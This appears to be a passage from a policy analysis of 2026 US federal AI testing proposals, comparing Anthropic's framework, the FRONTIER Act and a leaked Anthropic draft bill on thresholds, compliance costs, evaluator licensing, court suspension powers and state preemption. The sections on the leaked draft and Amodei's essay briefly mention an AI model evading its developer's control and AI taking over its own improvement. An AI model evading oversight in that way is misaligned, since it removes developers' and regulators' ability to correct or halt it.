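A worst-case test adds proportionally more to the cost of a small open-weight model than to that of a large one. But the thresholds in the laws discussed so far would not automatically cover a model as small as gpt-oss-120b, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train. For models that the laws do cover, the consequences of failing the tests matter more than the cost of running them, and those consequences are worse for open-weight developers. Under the White House framework, the direct burden falls on closed developers instead, because only they face the 30-day review.

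An American testing law would cover open-weight developers in the United States but could not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing a model in China. American customers could still download it unless the government also restricted its use. With a testing law alone, Anthropic would still face some of its cheapest competitors, while American open-weight developers paid to comply.

Anthropic's position is hard to explain as simple protectionism, because it opposed the ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected it most directly. But it supported limits on chips and distillation that would hold back the same Chinese companies, and tests that would be hardest on open-weight releases, which it has never made. This record is consistent with either a sincere fear of open release at the frontier or a preference for less conspicuous forms of protection. Anthropic's refusal to sign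 the letter doesn't show which motive it had, since a company with either one would have refused.

No study has yet measured how the framework affects competition. Evidence of harm would include banks and public agencies refusing open models that lack a government review, or American developers no longer publishing their best weights. American open models still have political support. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote them and to publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

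## Federal testing bills and Anthropic's proposals in 2026

The White House review of August 2026 is voluntary, but three proposals from the same year would require outside checks under federal law. Anthropic wrote two of them.

In June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of duties it wants governments to impose on the largest developers, including Anthropic. In July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

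In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page document is unfinished and does not mention the company (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

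| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's leaked draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Over 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Over 10^26 operations, and over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years | Over 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
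| Who evaluates | An independent evaluator | A compliance auditor and a licensed evaluator | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
| How often | "Regularly", with a new risk report to review every six months | Audit every year, evaluation at least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who licenses evaluators | Possibly the government | A new under secretary of commerce | Nobody |
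| Who pays evaluators | Left open; suggests government money or an industry fund | The developer | The developer |
| Who can block a model | Left open; an agency or a court | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| State law overridden | None, unless the federal rules are strong; then only rules on the same subjects | Rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | The same subjects, and state power to suspend a model |

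### Who would have to comply

Anthropic's framework sets a single threshold for all its duties. They would apply only to a company that develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so the financial test in Anthropic's framework decides most cases. The low computing threshold mainly prevents a rich company from avoiding coverage by training efficiently. Llama 3.1 405B would have brought Meta under Anthropic's framework but not under the FRONTIER Act.

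The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The lowest includes every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue or spending. By the day it deploys a new model, a frontier developer must publish a report covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of risk assessments made under its safety framework. Only companies in the higher tiers must write such a framework, so a small developer could apparently publish its report without testing for dangerous capabilities.

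Frontier developers of any size must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they have good reason to believe that a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did, send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and register with the Commerce Department. It can't develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. Registering only requires filing a form and paying a fee, and no official judges the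 model.

A "very large frontier developer" has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. Only these companies must also hire a licensed evaluator (an "independent verification organisation" in the bill). The evaluator judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate, whereas the auditor only checks whether the company kept its promises. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could favour popular products, since a model with a hundred million users has more benefits to count than a newcomer's, but newcomers are unlikely to meet the revenue and spending thresholds.

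Officials may raise any of these thresholds but can't lower them, which protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But the regulator would be powerless if better algorithms made dangerous models possible with less computing. This concern was part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

One of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not start-ups, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He also said the bill ties coverage to large research budgets, but that is true only of the upper two tiers. A start-up that paid for a $114 million training run would be in the lowest tier regardless of its other spending.

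The duties in that tier are light, but fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A young laboratory that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, about a quarter of what the training run cost. Google would face the same maximum. A court would probably not impose the maximum for a late report, but investors may still ask about it. Anthropic's framework handles differences in company size better, since its fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

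### Sacks and Amodei in August 2026

In mid-August David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, repeated his 2025 accusation that Anthropic was using fear to win regulation that would shut out its competitors. The occasion was an episode of the podcast he co-hosts, on which the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Dario Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said any such thing. Kahn (2026) describes the argument that followed in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

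Amodei replied in a post on X that regulation can lead to regulatory capture or restrain corporate power, depending on what the rule contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while advantaging smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capability.

Sacks answered that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He predicted queues for model testing and approval, and said the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also thought AI was too powerful for only a few to control.

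To check Amodei's claim, the table applies the thresholds in both sets of rules to five hypothetical companies. Each company earns all its revenue from AI, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Largest model (operations) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $200 million | No duties | Model reports and incident reports |
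| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $500 million | No duties | Also a safety framework and yearly audit |
| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $2 billion | All duties | Also a safety framework and yearly audit |
| 3 × 10^25 | $300 million | $2 billion | All duties | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | All duties | All duties, including a licensed evaluator |

Amodei is right about small companies. The first two laboratories have trained frontier models but would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, which is more lenient toward them than Congress's bill.

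The third company, a well-funded challenger with few customers, is a problem for Amodei's claim. It earns less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. But the framework would give it the same duties as Anthropic, including outside evaluation, because it spends heavily on research. The FRONTIER Act would not require it to use a licensed evaluator until it was much larger. The FRONTIER Act therefore fits Amodei's description better than Anthropic's own proposal does for the rivals most likely to threaten the leaders.

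OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's most direct competitors, can also afford to comply with every duty in these texts. This weakens Sacks's claim, as Kahn summarises it, that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow than family businesses do. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than developing frontier AI. Frontier AI also has only a handful of competitors, so losing one would matter more.

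### Growing across a threshold

Under Anthropic's framework, a company goes from having no duties to having all of them when it crosses the threshold. By the earlier estimates, two outside evaluations a year with secure access would cost $1.05 million, two risk reports $1.2 million, and automated tests and red-teaming for one new model about $355,000. The total is about $2.6 million, or 0.5% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million.

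A company might hold back its sales to avoid that cost, but only if it were very close to the threshold. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, $5.2 million in new sales would cover the full cost. A company expecting sales of more than about $505 million would therefore do better to cross the threshold and comply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company moves up through the tiers in smaller steps. Entering the "large" tier would cost roughly $1 million a year, made up of $375,000 for the auditor and $600,000 for staff to write and maintain the framework. That is 0.3% of the $333 million a year that a company in this tier must have spent on average. Because the bill adds up three years of revenue and spending, a company can anticipate crossing the threshold and can't avoid it by moving a few sales from December to January.

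Time could be a bigger difficulty than money. A company that enters the top tier has 90 days to hire a licensed evaluator. For the first companies covered, the duty begins only a year after the government licenses an evaluator with room for a client, but later entrants don't get that extra time. If the leaders had already booked every evaluator, a later entrant could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one, although a company of that size could presumably outbid another client.

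The FRONTIER Act would not create the queues for approval that Sacks predicts, because it lets a developer release a model without waiting for an evaluation. Anthropic's framework comes closer to what he fears. Under one of the enforcement options it lists, an agency could bar a company from deploying more models until it completed an overdue evaluation. Evaluations would also begin within six months of the law's enactment, whether or not enough evaluators existed by then. Together, these provisions could delay a release because every evaluator was busy.

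### Licensing and paying the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient. The three texts address this differently, which affects how much evaluations would cost.

To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would submit its planned benchmarks and methods and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Because an evaluator would risk its whole business by passing a bad model, evaluations should become stricter and probably more expensive.

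Licensing can also restrict the supply of evaluators, as Stigler argued about occupational licensing. The bill offsets this a little by protecting licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should make their work easier to insure. It also lets evaluators subcontract specialised work, so a small group of virologists could take part without its own licence. The auditors who check "large" developers need relevant expertise but no licence.

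The bill's June discussion draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July text contains no such funding. Omitting it seems a mistake, because a public testing centre could develop methods that every evaluator could use for free, and small developers would gain most from them.

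Anthropic's framework has the most ambitious ideas for keeping evaluators independent. Officials could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

The framework doesn't specify how companies would contribute to the fund, which could determine whether the rule burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose five large companies each earn $50 billion a year from AI and a sixth has just reached $500 million. If each needs two evaluations a year at $375,000 per evaluation, the fund must raise $4.5 million annually. Split equally, that is $750,000 per company. If they contribute in proportion to revenue, the smallest pays about $9,000. Proportional contributions would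 make the evaluator's fee a tiny percentage of each company's revenue instead of a fixed cost, and remove most of the large companies' advantage.

Under the leaked draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Developers would pay them, but the payment could not depend on the results.

### Who could take a model off the market

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" without first going to court. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No court could lift a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds.

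This power would apply to every frontier developer, including the smallest. A 45-day suspension, like any delay, would do the most harm to a laboratory with only one product. But exempting small developers would defeat the purpose, because a model that is about to cause a catastrophe is dangerous no matter who made it.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June included no comparable hearing or time limit. A president could probably still get around the clause by giving a different reason for the restriction.

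Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the Commerce Department to petition a federal court in Washington to suspend a model. The court could then have suspended it for an initial 45 days, but only if the danger was imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's control.

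Both bills use those numbers, which were the focus of press coverage. The important difference is that the draft would have required the government to prove its case before acting.

### State laws

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would override state law, is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States could no longer make AI developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report safety incidents. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

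The clause protects AI developers of every size, including those too small to have any federal duties. A start-up would no longer need a lawyer to check whether a new state frontier law applied to it. A large company would save little in fees, since the state laws are similar and one set of tests can satisfy them all. It would gain more from avoiding stricter future state rules.

Anthropic said in its framework that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the same narrow subjects. The leaked draft did not meet that condition, because it would have overridden state rules on evaluation without including the licensing, ratings and random assignment that the framework had suggested.

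The federal draft would also have overridden the evaluations that Massachusetts was considering, which Anthropic publicly supported. It is reasonable to want one national rule instead of several state rules, but the draft had no standards for evaluators, whereas the Massachusetts attorney general would set them.

### Why safety advocates attacked the draft

Critics of mandatory testing accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too demanding, but when its draft bill leaked, supporters of strict rules accused it of wanting rules that are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety.

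His first complaint was about the evaluators, and he quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His second was about the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending such models.

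Hashim also objected that under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He thought the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and AI that automates AI research.

The draft is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic wants testing to keep out competitors. Evaluators competing on price and leniency would produce cheap tests that nearly any developer could pass, so the tests would not drive rivals out of the market.

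The draft better fits the other kind of capture, in which an industry gets a weak rule at the public's expense. Anthropic also had its own reason to want protection from the government, because it had lost two products to export controls that summer. Hashim and other critics gave this explanation, and it seems the most likely one.

The draft's threshold of 10^25 operations gives the moat theory some support. It is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the draft would count some much smaller companies as frontier developers. However, Rijo describes two tiers, with the main duties falling on the biggest laboratories.

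### Anthropic's response

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on social media. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language because congressional offices had asked to see them in that form, and that it left out some measures Anthropic would like.

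He promised to revise the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough", so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure companies can shut down their models. He defended going through a court to halt a model, since this is a substantial power that a government could abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it. He noted that the harm thresholds came from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider them.

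Cimino had compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz objected that a court can issue a temporary order in such cases without notifying the employer. He thought officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, particularly since an evaluator chosen by the laboratory might be the government's only source of information from inside it.

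Cimino's promises make the draft a poor guide to what Anthropic will finally support. But Anthropic chose to ask for less in this first draft than in its published framework.

### Amodei's November essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of stricter legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the second part of a September essay that called for slower AI development. Amodei lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

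Testing would be compulsory, and either the government or licensed evaluators would carry it out. That would correct the fault Bullock had identified in the leaked draft. Embedded evaluators would go further than anything in the three earlier texts, because they would work inside a company with access like an employee's instead of coming in twice a year to review a report.

Four embedded evaluators would cost about $1.2 million a year at $300,000 each. That is 0.24% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the money would hardly matter. Giving outsiders unrestricted access to the company is a larger concession, particularly for a challenger whose main asset is a training method that its rivals don't know. The evaluators would need strict rules about moving between companies.

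Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so it would have less to change than some competitors. But Amodei says a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and the leading companies could presumably all take them.

The last two principles raise an issue for competition that testing does not. If the leaders all had to slow down together, each could spend less on racing the others, which is close to what members of a cartel try to achieve by agreement. Whether they would profit depends on who else had to slow down, so any such law would need close attention to whom it covers. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let companies just behind catch up with the leaders, while one that also applied to the followers could lock every company into its current position. Amodei wants to give safety research time to keep up, and a slowdown might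 be worth a loss of competition if the danger is as great as he thinks.

### The four tests

The FRONTIER Act adds duties as companies grow, which partly reverses the usual tendency of fixed costs to weigh most on small companies. The smallest developer in the lowest tier might spend $75,000 on compliance, less than 0.1% of the cost of its training run. The smallest "large" developer would spend about 0.3% of its yearly AI budget, and the smallest "very large" one would spend roughly $2 million, or 0.06% of an average yearly AI budget of $3.3 billion. Under Anthropic's framework, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.5% of that revenue on compliance, about 130 times Anthropic's share, but could afford it.

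All three proposals would cover the leaders' main American competitors. None would automatically cover a model trained with as little computing as the one underlying DeepSeek's R1. The FRONTIER Act would also not cover efficient models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, even from very rich companies. Its wording appears to cover foreign developers that do business in the United States, but the government could hardly enforce it in China.

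Anthropic's positions are mixed evidence on whether mandatory tests protect large developers. It proposed the framework, the most demanding duties that any large developer has drafted for itself, and in November it asked for more. But when it wrote a bill, it chose cheap evaluations and strong protection from the government. It has consistently exempted small companies, but not well-funded challengers. Some in the industry resisted the auditing rules in the FRONTIER Act's June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That resistance would be strange if large developers expected the rules to protect them.

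None of these proposals is law, so they have had no effect on competition. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on barriers facing new evaluators, but not on barriers facing new AI developers.
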